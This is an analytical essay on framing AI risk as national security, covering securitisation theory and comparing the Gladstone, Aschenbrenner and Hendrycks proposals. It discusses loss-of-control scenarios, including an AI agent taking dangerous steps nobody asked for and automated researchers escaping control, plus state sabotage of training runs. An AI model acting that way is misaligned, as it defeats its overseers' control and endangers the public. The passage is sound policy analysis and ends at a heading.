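# How presenting AI risk as a national security matter affects advocacy and credibility

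## What a security framing is and what securitisation theory says about it

A security framing of AI risk describes the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence as threats that defence, intelligence or security institutions should handle. Since about 2018, and more often since 2023, researchers, campaigners, company executives and officials have framed their warnings about AI this way, mainly in the United States and the United Kingdom. By then, scholars of international relations had spent decades studying how migration, climate change and other subjects became security issues, and they have a vocabulary for the process. They have done much less research on whether the security label makes people believe a warning about AI. There is little direct evidence on that question, and most claims about it rest on argument or anecdote.

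### One warning in two phrasings

A campaigner who warns that an AI model could help someone build a biological weapon can frame the risk as a product safety problem. In that framing, the model has a dangerous defect, which the company should repair before putting it on sale. The problem then goes to a department of commerce, technology or consumer protection, whose officials would consult the company's engineers, outside testers, academic biologists and product liability lawyers. The remedy is a better product, with damages if the product does harm. A 2025 letter in *Nature Biotechnology*, which Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* summarises, made this kind of argument when it called for developers to build safeguards into biological AI tools from the start, before dangerous capabilities are widely available.

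The same campaigner can say instead that terrorists or a hostile state could use the model to kill large numbers of people. Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, the UK's domestic intelligence agency, framed AI this way on 13 October 2026 when he warned that it could change the biological weapons threat, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks*. MI5 answers to the Home Secretary, so a different minister is now responsible. The experts are intelligence analysts and weapons specialists, some of whom use secret material that the product lawyers will never see. The remedies now include classified testing, limits on who may use the model and, in the most extreme case, compulsory state powers.

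*Deterrence by Resilience*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), covers both kinds of remedy, lawsuits and presidential orders, for the same danger. One appendix deals with liability for the biological risks of AI models. The next deals with the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a US president direct private industry in the name of national defence.

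A government can adopt a security framing without moving the work to a security agency. According to the Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, the Trump administration's plan made biological risk part of a national security evaluation task led by CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Department of Commerce, so the work formally stayed on the product-safety side of government. However, its purpose and the agencies taking part changed. According to the newsletter item *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, CAISI oversees a multi-agency group called TRAINS, and its tests concentrate on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. When CAISI agreed to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, its director, Chris Fall, spoke of AI's "national security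 implications", Cybersecurity Dive reported.

Scientists can still play a central role when an issue is framed as a security matter. Steph Guerra, who built up the US government's capacity to test AI models for national security vulnerabilities, is a biologist with a doctorate in cancer research, as she says in RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026). A product regulator might also have consulted a biologist like her, but would have asked her different questions.

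Safety is about harm in general, including harm from faults that nobody intended, while security usually implies an attacker. In aviation, checking a wing for cracks is a safety measure, while searching passengers is a security measure. *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) makes this distinction and argues that both matter. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, published it in the week the UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. The group wrote that worrying only about misuse is like ignoring the safety of an aeroplane and worrying only about who the pilot is.

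Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. Translators of Chinese documents on AI therefore have to choose between the two, and an English reader may mistake a sentence about faulty systems for one about enemies, or the reverse. The group also calls English one of the few languages that make the distinction, but it gives no count, and French also has two words, *sûreté* and *sécurité*.

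### Four claims under one label

Someone who calls AI a national security issue may mean any of four things.

A security framing may focus on the risk that a rival state will get ahead in AI. The danger then lies in who owns the AI, which can work exactly as its makers intend. The usual answer is to build faster and keep advanced chips away from the rival.

The speaker may instead mean misuse, which is deliberate harm that people cause with AI, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The response to misuse is to restrict what models will do and for whom, and to guard the other things an attacker needs. In 2026 the US government imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA for this reason, according to a *Science* headline in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*.

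A third worry is that someone will steal an AI model's weights, the file of numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies the file can run the model without paying for the training and can try to remove its safeguards. The obvious remedy is better cybersecurity at the AI company. This appeals both to people who want to beat China and to people who fear terrorists, so they can easily agree on the measure without agreeing on the danger.

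Loss of control is the fear that AI systems will act against human intentions and that nobody will be able to stop them reliably. It differs from the other threats because it needs no foreign enemy and threatens the rival state as much as one's own. It also doesn't fit neatly under either "safety" or "security", since the harm begins as a fault in a product and ends with something that behaves like an attacker. The natural remedy is to hold a system back until its makers can control it, which is nearly the opposite of building faster.

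The biological example shows that the claims are easy to confuse. A terrorist who gets coaching from a model is misusing it, whereas an AI agent that takes a dangerous step no supervisor asked for, while pursuing a permitted research goal, is closer to loss of control. Homeland Security News Wire distinguishes the two and notes that there is no public evidence of an agent starting a biological weapons project on its own.

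*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025), from the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, examines which of these claims conflict. A state that forces its developers to limit what models can do in biology protects its neighbours as well as itself. A state that makes companies lock up their weights to keep them from China also keeps them from criminals. The paper compares this with the United States ending its biological weapons programme to stop such weapons spreading to its adversaries, which lowered the risk of attack for the whole world. By contrast, the paper argues, the claim about a rival getting ahead leads governments to put more money into the race and take less care, and in the extreme case one strikes another's data centres before it falls too far behind. These are reasoned scenarios, not findings, but they show why it matters which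 claim an audience has accepted, since a senator who agrees that "AI is a national security issue" may have agreed to any of the four.

### How an issue becomes a security issue

The Copenhagen School, a group of scholars named after the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute, developed the standard account of the process and called it securitisation. The school's main text is *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998) by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde.

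Securitisation theory starts from the philosopher J. L. Austin's observation that people can act by speaking, as when someone marries by saying "I do" at a wedding. In a 1995 chapter, *Securitization and Desecuritization*, Wæver argued that the word "security" works this way. By saying it, a state representative moves a problem into a special area and claims "a special right to use whatever means are necessary" to block it.

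Suppose a home secretary tells Parliament that AI-designed pathogens could destroy the country within ten years, and asks for the power to seize any model without a court order. She is the securitising actor, the person who declares the threat. Such people tend to hold office or have some other standing, because their audience has to take them seriously. The pathogens are the threat, which she has to present as existential, a matter of survival. The country is the referent object, the thing whose survival is at stake. Parliament is the audience. Seizure without a court order is the exceptional measure, a step outside the normal rules. Her speech alone is what the school calls a securitising move. The issue is securitised only if Parliament accepts both the threat and the need for the measure.

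Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) places issues on a scale from non-political to political to securitised. Governments handle political issues by the ordinary rules, and people argue about them in public. Once an issue is securitised, those rules no longer apply. Traffic accidents kill far more people each year than terrorists do, yet only terrorism has been used to justify mass surveillance and the suspension of civil rights.

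By this standard, a good deal of security talk about AI is not securitisation. Someone who says only that AI could change the biological weapons threat has not named anything whose survival is at stake or asked for special powers. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells make the same point about policy. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to report on their training and test results, and drug makers and aircraft builders routinely have similar duties. By contrast, a regime in which the government registered, monitored and controlled every AI system above some level of capability would probably need securitisation first. The line is less clear than they suggest, though, because Biden's order relied on defence powers, under the Defense Production Act, to impose this ordinary reporting duty.

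To describe this middle ground, the two researchers separate a logic of threat from a logic of risk. Officials who speak of threat name an adversary and want urgent, exceptional action, while those who speak of risk describe conditions that could lead to harm and want precautions, such as monitoring and safety margins. The researchers coded 25 texts from American government bodies, technical organisations and the press. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, 10.67% of the coded passages were about militarisation and 3.34% were about regulation. In Biden's order, the figures were 1.60% and 20.32%. However, the sample is small, the researchers picked it themselves, and counting passages doesn't show whether any audience accepted what the speakers wrote.

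The audience is the weakest part of the theory. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, in *‘Securitization’ revisited*, report a common complaint that the founders never made clear who the audience is or how a researcher could tell that it had agreed. There may be several audiences (the public, political elites, technical officials, scientists), and they may disagree. In 2003, for example, Tony Blair won Parliament's formal approval for the invasion of Iraq without the moral support of the British public. Rita Floyd's *Security and the Environment* drops the requirement that an audience agree. For Floyd, securitisation has happened once the relevant body changes its behaviour and cites the declared threat as its reason. An agency that starts testing AI models on national security grounds easily passes Floyd's test, but the Copenhagen test would still require an audience that accepted that there was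 a threat to survival.

Securitisation theory is not meant to settle whether a threat is real. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde wrote that they "do not try to peek behind this" to judge the threat itself. Calling a warning a securitising move therefore doesn't accuse anyone of exaggerating, because people can securitise real and imaginary dangers in the same way. Experiments have to test whether AI helps people build biological weapons, and the results so far are mixed. EconoTimes reported that the UK AI Security Institute found models had become better at answering biology questions but still struggled to design a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that laboratories use to carry genes) from start to finish. An analysis by SecureBio and RAND of a 2025 laboratory study with novices, listed in Homeland Security News Wire, found that language models frequently gave incorrect advice.

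The theory's founders thought securitisation was generally bad, because it shuts down democratic argument and can start a spiral in which each state arms against the other's precautions. They accepted that it is sometimes unavoidable and that it can win attention for a neglected problem. Floyd objects that the judgement should depend on who benefits, and some writers on climate change want more securitisation because they think only an emergency will free up enough resources.

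### One country or all of humanity

The home secretary in the example wanted to protect one country, and when the referent object is a single state, the process is national securitisation. When the object is larger, Buzan and Wæver call the process macrosecuritisation, a term they introduced in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009). For AI, the larger object is humanity. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 2023, which put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war, is a macrosecuritising move. "Situational Awareness", a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, is closer to national securitisation, since the danger it describes is that China will overtake the United States and the "free world" it leads. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify both texts this way, and find that most of the scientific and technical statements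 in their sample treat humanity as the referent object.

Security claims are harder to make on behalf of humanity than on behalf of a state. Buzan and Wæver's explanation is that states easily cast one another as threats, whereas it is hard to find an audience for a claim about the whole world. Wæver had gone further in 1995 and denied that there was any tradition of "security" apart from the state. On his view, a campaigner who uses the word on humanity's behalf also brings in its associations with the state and its enemies. Others have tried to build the missing tradition. *Existential security* (Sears, 2020) proposed a security policy whose referent object is humankind and whose methods include mutual restraint. Sears's later historical work on why great powers have so often failed to act on threats to everyone is the main source for the case against national securitisation of AI.

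### What credibility means

Members of Parliament can grant a home secretary her emergency powers even if they don't trust her. Credibility is the degree to which an audience thinks a speaker is competent, honest and not moved by self-interest, and a speaker can have some of these qualities without the others. An engineer at an AI company plainly knows the technology, but listeners may still suspect that he is inventing the danger, or that he believes in it but mentions it because frightening products sell. War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* observes that people have taken insiders' warnings for anything from "prescient humility" to a hoax or a marketing stunt. This is one writer's impression, not a survey finding, but people who call a warning a hoax are doubting the speaker's honesty, and people who call it a marketing stunt are doubting his motives, while neither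 accusation implies that he doesn't know the subject.

Floyd tests for self-interest by comparing what officials said about a threat with what they then did. Where the two don't match, she concludes that the officials themselves benefited, for instance by keeping their funding. She reads the Clinton administration's talk of environmental security this way. Many people judge AI companies and security agencies by a cruder test, looking only at who gains. That test is unreliable because someone can benefit from a warning that is both sincere and true.

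Support for a policy doesn't measure any of the three parts of credibility. A legislator may vote for compulsory testing of AI models to look tough on China while privately distrusting the executive who asked for it. Another may trust that executive completely but vote no because the bill is badly drafted. A pollster who finds that more people back a rule after reading a security message has learned something about the rule's appeal. To learn how the framing affects credibility, she would have to ask whether the speaker seems to know the subject, tell the truth and have nothing to gain, and she would have to change only the framing while keeping the speaker the same.

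## Three proposals that presented AI risk as a national security threat

Outside an experiment, warnings differ in more than their framing. Three American documents published between March 2024 and March 2025 presented advanced AI as a national security threat, but their authors had different fears and made different recommendations. A small consulting firm wrote one for the State Department. A researcher whom OpenAI had just fired published another on his own. The head of an AI safety organisation and two technology executives wrote the last, warning that a government project of the kind the researcher expected would invite Chinese sabotage.

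### Gladstone's plan for a licensing agency

In October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the State Department commissioned a study of advanced AI through its Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which works to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The bureau paid $250,000, VentureBeat reported. The contractor was Gladstone AI, a four-person firm that, according to GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*, had opened the year before to write such reports and brief officials.

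*Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) drew on thirteen months of work and conversations with more than 200 people in the American, British and Canadian governments, cloud companies, safety organisations and leading AI companies. Some of the contacts inside the AI companies were informal. Brothers Edouard and Jeremie Harris founded Gladstone, and Mark Beall told VentureBeat that he used to head AI policy at the Department of Defense. The US government paid for the report but did not endorse its views, which a notice on the first page attributes to the authors. Some headlines gave the government's funding more prominence than the authors, such as WORLD's *Report commissioned by Biden administration gives dire warning about AI*, which left out Gladstone.

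Harris and colleagues blame competition between AI companies, which pushes each of them to spend on more capable systems at the expense of safety and security. The executive summary never mentions China. They fear that someone will use AI as a weapon, perhaps after stealing it from an American company, or that a company will lose control of a system it has built. They call such risks "WMD-like", a term that would have been familiar to a bureau that deals with weapons of mass destruction.

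They wanted the president to act first, because they thought AI could advance faster than ordinary policymaking. Within one to three years, the executive branch would set up an observatory to track advanced AI, impose interim safeguards on developers and control the supply of AI chips. Officials would meanwhile draw up contingency plans and fund research on keeping AI systems under control. Congress would then create a Frontier AI Systems Administration with the power to license the development and deployment of advanced AI. Congress would also make developers liable, in some cases criminally, for the harm their systems do. The last step would be to write the same rules into international law and create an International AI Agency to check that countries complied.

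CDO Magazine, a trade publication, highlighted the proposal to regulate the computing power that companies use to train models. Harris and colleagues measure how strict such regulation is by its "breakout" time, the time an actor starting from nothing would need to train a system as good as the current best. In the simplest case, this is the total computation needed for training, C, divided by the computation the actor can do in a month, R. In their worked example, the target is 18 months for a model equal to GPT-4, under worst-case assumptions, so regulators would have to limit R to C/18. If better training methods later halved C, regulators would have to halve R as well. A fixed limit would soon be too loose, and Harris and colleagues expected regulators to choose their own thresholds and keep updating them. The executive summary gives no figure for the limit.

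Gladstone released the plan on 11 March 2024. Its most widely repeated line, also found in WebJosh's *AI could pose 'extinction-level' threat to humans and the US must intervene*, was that the most advanced systems could, in a worst case, "pose an extinction-level threat to the human species". Claims Journal (2024), an insurance trade publication, set out the plan's sequence of steps.

William Falcon, who runs the open-source AI company Lightning AI, mocked the claim that open-source AI "will cause" an extinction event, although Gladstone had written "could". Other critics attacked the authors and their methods. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, pointed out that Edouard Harris had once called the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment about an AI that turns everything into paperclips, "a very deep and interesting question". Aidan Gomez, the head of the AI company Cohere, told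 VentureBeat that a post on X summed up his view. The post apparently complained that the survey was unscientific, and someone replied that a Twitter poll would have been more representative. The executive summary says only that the conversations informed the plan, not that the sample was representative. A government commission and the language of weapons didn't stop these critics from doubting the authors' judgement, but a handful of social media posts can't show what officials or the public thought.

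On the day of the release, Beall, who had by then left Gladstone, launched Americans for AI Safety, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise unlimited sums to campaign independently of candidates). He founded it with a Republican consultant and promised to work with both parties. VentureBeat's reporter thought it strange that the launch coincided with the release of an apparently non-political report. Jeremie Harris replied that Gladstone had no part in the timing, had taken no outside funding and had served the State Department as a neutral source of expertise.

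### Aschenbrenner's route to "The Project"

Aschenbrenner (2024) wrote *Situational Awareness* without a client. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people, until the company fired him in April 2024. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he said that he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document and that OpenAI treated this as a leak. In June he posted the 165-page essay publicly online and launched an AI investment fund alongside it. He wrote for general readers because he believed that only a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco, understood what was coming.

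Aschenbrenner began by estimating that the computing power behind the best models grew by about half an order of magnitude, or roughly threefold, each year, and that better algorithms added a similar gain, for a combined gain of about tenfold a year. (If algorithms improve at that rate, Gladstone's regulators would have to cut the permitted computing power by about two thirds a year to keep their 18 months.) He then added the gains from turning chatbots into agents that can use tools and carry out long tasks, and concluded it was "strikingly plausible" that models would do the work of an AI researcher by 2027.

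Aschenbrenner expected companies to then run hundreds of millions of these automated researchers, which would make a decade's worth of progress on algorithms in about a year. This would lead to superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly everything. Whoever had it first could develop weapons that made existing armies obsolete, so a lead of a few months might decide a war. He thought China could compete because it builds power stations faster than the United States. China might not even need to compete, because American companies guarded their secrets so badly that Chinese spies could steal the algorithms or the weights of finished models.

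Aschenbrenner argued that the risk of losing control of AI was a reason to get well ahead of China first. A country with a two-year lead could stop for six months to work on safety, while one with a two-month lead would press on for fear of being overtaken. Critics of national securitisation think that this advice feeds the race it describes. Aschenbrenner dismissed hopes of an early treaty as "fanciful". He thought that once the United States was clearly going to win, it could offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for accepting limits on the spread of the technology.

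He didn't think companies could manage any of this. He thought they couldn't keep Chinese intelligence out by themselves, and that it was absurd to let a chief executive command what would be the most powerful weapon in the world. He therefore expected the US government to take charge of the work by 2027 or 2028, through what he called "The Project". This would be looser than nationalisation, more like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The leading companies would more or less voluntarily merge their efforts, Congress would find trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

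It is hard to tell how much of this is a proposal and how much is a prediction. Aschenbrenner wrote that his main claim was "not normative, but descriptive", yet a few pages later he titled a section "Why The Project is the only way". He does give reasons for wanting The Project. But arguments about whether the government should step in will seem rather irrelevant to a reader who already believes that it will.

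Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) picked out ten points from the essay and called it a useful synthesis of high-level conversations in Silicon Valley, but warned that it relied on a lot of speculation. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024) featured Aschenbrenner and the essay at an event on 30 September. The following year, *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which links to the essay, addressed the practical problems of such a project, such as the risk that Chinese-made components in its data centres would be secretly sabotaged.

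### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) opposed such a project and argued that the best way to deal with AI was "to view it through a national security lens". Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, whose 2023 statement on extinction risk had instead been made on behalf of all humanity. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. The paper's acknowledgements name no funder.

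Hendrycks and his co-authors wrote one version of the paper for experts and another for lay readers. In a Lawfare podcast, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), the legal scholar Kevin Frazier asked Hendrycks about the paper's timing. Hendrycks answered that AI might soon become much more prominent, and that when people asked what to do there should be "at least something lying around".

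*Superintelligence Strategy* identified three threats to national security: rival states, terrorists and AI systems that escape human control. It rejected leaving companies alone because this would put dangerous systems in anyone's hands. It also rejected a voluntary pause, because armed forces want exactly the capabilities that would trigger one and nobody could check that the others had stopped. It opposed a government project aimed at a monopoly on the grounds that China would not wait passively for the result.

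They proposed relying on what they called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Suppose the United States has AI systems do AI research with no people involved. Ten thousand copies of a system might each work at a hundred times human speed, and even if this made progress only ten times faster overall, a decade of development would fit into a year. The United States might lose control of the result, which would endanger everyone, including China, or it might keep control and be able to dictate terms. Since either outcome threatens China's survival, China has a strong reason to stop the project before it finishes.

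China also has the means to sabotage an AI company. Its spies can read the company's internal messages, and its hackers can quietly corrupt the training to make the model worse. Training is unpredictable enough that the company may never find out why. If that fails, the hackers can openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply. China could then escalate to missile strikes on the data centre and threats against targets unrelated to AI.

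The American government could do little to prevent this. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build, bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. Both the Americans and the Chinese hold back because they expect sabotage, and they need no treaty as long as both understand their position.

The name MAIM alludes to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which a side that launched a nuclear attack would have been destroyed in return. The parallel is loose, as Hendrycks himself told Frazier. Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, while under MAIM it threatens to disable an AI project before the project can hurt anyone.

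Hendrycks and colleagues thought governments would have to work to keep this stand-off stable. They wanted each side to make clear how it would escalate, from spying up to missile strikes, so that neither would mistake sabotage for the start of a war. They argued that large data centres should be far from cities, and that governments should prepare better cyberattacks so that they wouldn't need missiles. Governments should also let rivals inspect enough to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service. They hoped the powers would eventually develop superintelligence slowly and under joint supervision.

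Aschenbrenner had stated the main strategic objection nine months earlier, when he wrote about arms control in general. If a few months' lead gives one state a decisive advantage, each has a huge incentive to race ahead in secret, and he thought any balance under those conditions would be "extremely unstable". He too expected states to want to disable one another's data centres, but he saw this as an incentive to strike first and possibly a path to world war. The two sides of the argument therefore disagree about whether this temptation would keep the peace.

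Hendrycks replied that nobody could race ahead unseen. He told Frazier that satellites would spot a trillion-dollar data centre in the desert, and that people would notice if several hundred leading researchers went missing. He and his co-authors agreed with Aschenbrenner that states would break a treaty with no force behind it, and they counted on the threat of sabotage to provide that force. They also argued that cyberattacks would usually be enough and that missile strikes were probably unnecessary.

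MAIM works well against a giant new building. It works less well against a company that quietly switches its existing data centres to automated research, because a rival would have to know what the computers were doing. The proposal relied on espionage and inspections to find out, including inspections by AI systems, which it acknowledged were speculative. Deterrence also requires both sides to know about it. The paper's abstract presents MAIM as a description of the existing situation, but Hendrycks told Frazier that China probably wasn't aware of the idea and that he was describing a situation that might exist later.

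Deterrence does little against terrorists, so the paper's second part, nonproliferation, aims to keep dangerous AI out of their reach. Governments would track advanced chips as they track enriched uranium. Each sale would need a licence, and the chips would report their location and shut down if smuggled. Companies would protect their models' weights and check the identity of users who want access to dangerous biology. Governments would test whether a model's safeguards stop it from helping people build weapons, and would agree with one another never to release the weights of models as capable as an expert virologist.

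The last part, competitiveness, covers what a state needs to stay strong while the stand-off lasts. The paper recommended building chip factories at home, because a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would cut off the West's supply. It also recommended secure supplies of drones, easier immigration for AI scientists and legal rules for AI agents. A reader who cares mainly about American power could support all of these measures without thinking about superintelligence.

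### Where they disagree

The table sets the three proposals side by side.

| | Harris and colleagues | Aschenbrenner | Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Published** | March 2024 | June 2024 | March 2025 |
| **Who paid** | State Department | No client | No funder in the acknowledgements |
| **Who should act** | President, then Congress | The US government, with the AI companies | Governments, including rivals |
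| **Main threat** | Misuse and loss of control, made worse by competition between companies | China reaching superintelligence first | Any state's bid for a monopoly, terrorism, loss of control |
| **Main request** | Licensing and limits on computing power | Secure laboratories and a government-led project | Deterrence by sabotage, chip tracking, domestic chip factories |
| **International agreement** | Treaty rules and a monitoring agency | A deal once the US is clearly winning | A stand-off first, then inspection and joint supervision |
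| **Reception** | Wide news coverage, attacks on methods and authors | Press summaries, a Stanford event | A Lawfare podcast interview |

Their sharpest disagreement is about how strict security at AI companies should be. Aschenbrenner wanted the companies to be able to keep out the Chinese state, which would mean strict vetting, constant monitoring and limits on researchers' freedom to leave. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted only enough security to stop terrorists and disloyal employees. They wrote that more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals, and that many others would struggle to get a security clearance, so the stricter standard would drive away the people on whom the American lead depends. It would also make sabotage more likely under MAIM, because a rival that cannot see into a project has to assume the worst about it.

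The three proposals also differ on licensing. Gladstone wanted an agency that could refuse permission to build or deploy a system. Hendrycks and colleagues thought safeguards changed too fast for government licences and preferred to make companies pay if someone used their models to do great harm. Aschenbrenner thought plans to license advanced AI were well meant but rested on "a category error", because the US government would never leave superintelligence to a start-up.

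### Attention and policy

Most of the changes the three proposals called for have not happened. Congress has not created the licensing agency that Gladstone proposed. The United States did control exports of advanced chips, but it introduced the main rules in October 2022, before Gladstone had produced anything.

*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of his forecasts as of 21 May 2026, found that most of those it examined on technology and infrastructure had come true or were on course. His political forecasts had fared worse. The companies had not merged, Congress had not provided the trillions of dollars, no coalition of democracies had formed, and Washington had loosened its export controls. These findings are provisional because some of his forecasts run to 2028 or later. They suggest that he predicted technology better than politics, and that his accuracy about technology did not bring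 about the policy response he forecast.

The essay's most likely influence was on a recommendation that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made in November 2024, five months after the essay. Hendrycks and colleagues describe it as a proposal for a Manhattan Project to build superintelligence. The proposal obviously resembles The Project, but a commission focused on competition with China could have arrived at the idea by itself. Showing that the essay mattered would require drafts, citations or testimony from the commissioners, since the order of the dates isn't enough. The recommendation also doesn't commit the government to anything.

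The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also resembles parts of the essay. Researchers at IAPS, an AI policy think tank, welcomed its call for high-security data centres for military and intelligence use. IST, the Institute for Security and Technology, supported its emphasis on preventing the theft of models. But Gladstone had warned about theft three months before Aschenbrenner did, and IST runs its own task force on defending AI companies against the most capable states. Because several groups were pressing for much the same thing, nobody can credit the result to one essay. The plan also differs from the essay in that its high-security data centres are for the armed forces and intelligence agencies, whereas Aschenbrenner's main demand was to lock down private laboratories.

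There is even less evidence about whether *Superintelligence Strategy* influenced policy. Neither Washington nor Beijing has announced a doctrine of mutual sabotage. Hendrycks and his co-authors had urged the US government not to start a superintelligence project, and it had not started one by May 2026, but it could have had many other reasons for leaving the work to companies.

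## The race with China as an argument for and against safety rules

Aschenbrenner used the fear of China to argue for tighter security at AI companies. In the same year, opponents of a California safety bill used it to argue against regulating those companies. Both relied on the race framing, the claim that the United States must develop AI faster than China to stay secure.

People who worry about AI safety have mostly wanted to protect the American lead by slowing China, because a longer lead would give American companies time to be careful. Opponents of safety rules answer that each rule shortens the lead. Who is right depends on how long the lead is, how much a rule delays American companies, and what a country could do with a few months' advantage.

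### From the commission to the chip controls

*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, says American fears of losing to China began in 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer discloses that its main funder also funded two of the think tanks in the article.

American companies soon used the rivalry to seek government money and argue against regulation. According to the New Yorker, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later decided that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that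 restricting work on facial recognition would make the United States fall behind Chinese competitors. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the law professor Gilad Abiri (2025), Zuckerberg's notes for the hearing also included the claim that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Eric Schmidt chaired, recommended policies for competing with China, including more federal money for research, five times as much Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them.

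According to Transformer, WIRED traced the work behind the controls to a few people who had overlapped at CSET, a Georgetown think tank, and in the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had worked for the commission and had researched existential risk at Oxford. The report therefore likely influenced the controls. It is less clear how much the fear of extinction mattered compared with the ordinary military reasons for denying China chips.

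Safety advocates could easily support export controls without fighting the AI companies, because the controls restrict what chip sellers may send to China and require no safety measures from American AI developers.

### Amodei's entente

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which researchers founded after OpenAI's pace alarmed them. In July 2023 he warned the Senate of "extraordinarily grave threats" to national security within two or three years. He also argued that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* developed this argument into an "entente strategy", an idea he credited to a RAND draft. Allied countries would build up AI quickly while keeping advanced chips from their rivals. In Transformer's summary, authoritarian countries would then have to choose between becoming liberal democracies, with a share of the economic benefits,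 and facing a superior army equipped with AI. Aschenbrenner proposed a milder deal that included a promise not to interfere in China's affairs.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones, apparently at much lower cost. Amodei and David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, each treated the release as support for a policy he already favoured. Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that it made export controls "even more existentially important". Sacks thought it proved Trump right to have cancelled Biden's executive order, because the order had restricted American companies without regard to whether China would do the same.

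Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argues that democracies must lead in AI and will keep their advantage in computing power unless they squander it. Tarun Chhabra (2025), who also appears in WIRED's account of the controls, testified for Anthropic in the Senate. He said the Biden administration had not acted quickly or decisively enough, and that access to advanced chips was the most important factor the United States could control in China's catching up.

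In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark accepted American national security as the standard for judging the entente strategy, but argued that the strategy did not meet it. A critic in the magazine Current Affairs rejected that standard. The critic found Amodei's division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies "shockingly simplistic", and was alarmed that he wanted to give such power to the US military.

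### The case against regulation

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, paid for a website that urged Californians to lobby their assembly members and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Marc Andreessen, one of the firm's founders, had already written that Chinese dominance was the greatest risk of AI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but it isn't clear that the argument about China had much to do with his decision. His stated objection was that the bill covered only the largest models and ignored where companies used them. A year later he signed a narrower law on the biggest developers.

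In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters said that without it the United States would lose to China. Congress did not enact the ban.

Two months earlier, OpenAI had sent the government its suggestions for the AI Action Plan. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China, with at least one in every proposal, including those for faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules for training data. OpenAI also said state laws could undermine national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government instead. Google wanted federal law to override state laws on advanced models. Anthropic also invoked the rivalry when it asked officials to remove barriers to deploying AI quickly and to build up the government's ability to test any powerful system. The number of mentions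 is a sign of how much OpenAI relied on the argument, but not of whether any official found it convincing.

People who accept the same premise also disagree about chip exports. Nvidia, which sells the chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world, and Sacks would rather have Chinese AI run on American chips than push China to make its own. Anthropic favors the opposite policy for the same stated purpose.

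The AI industry has since taken the argument into election campaigns. In August 2025 OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC that raised over $100 million. It opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta launched two super PACs of its own and funded the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that ran advertisements telling viewers the United States was in an AI race with China.

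### Abiri's objection

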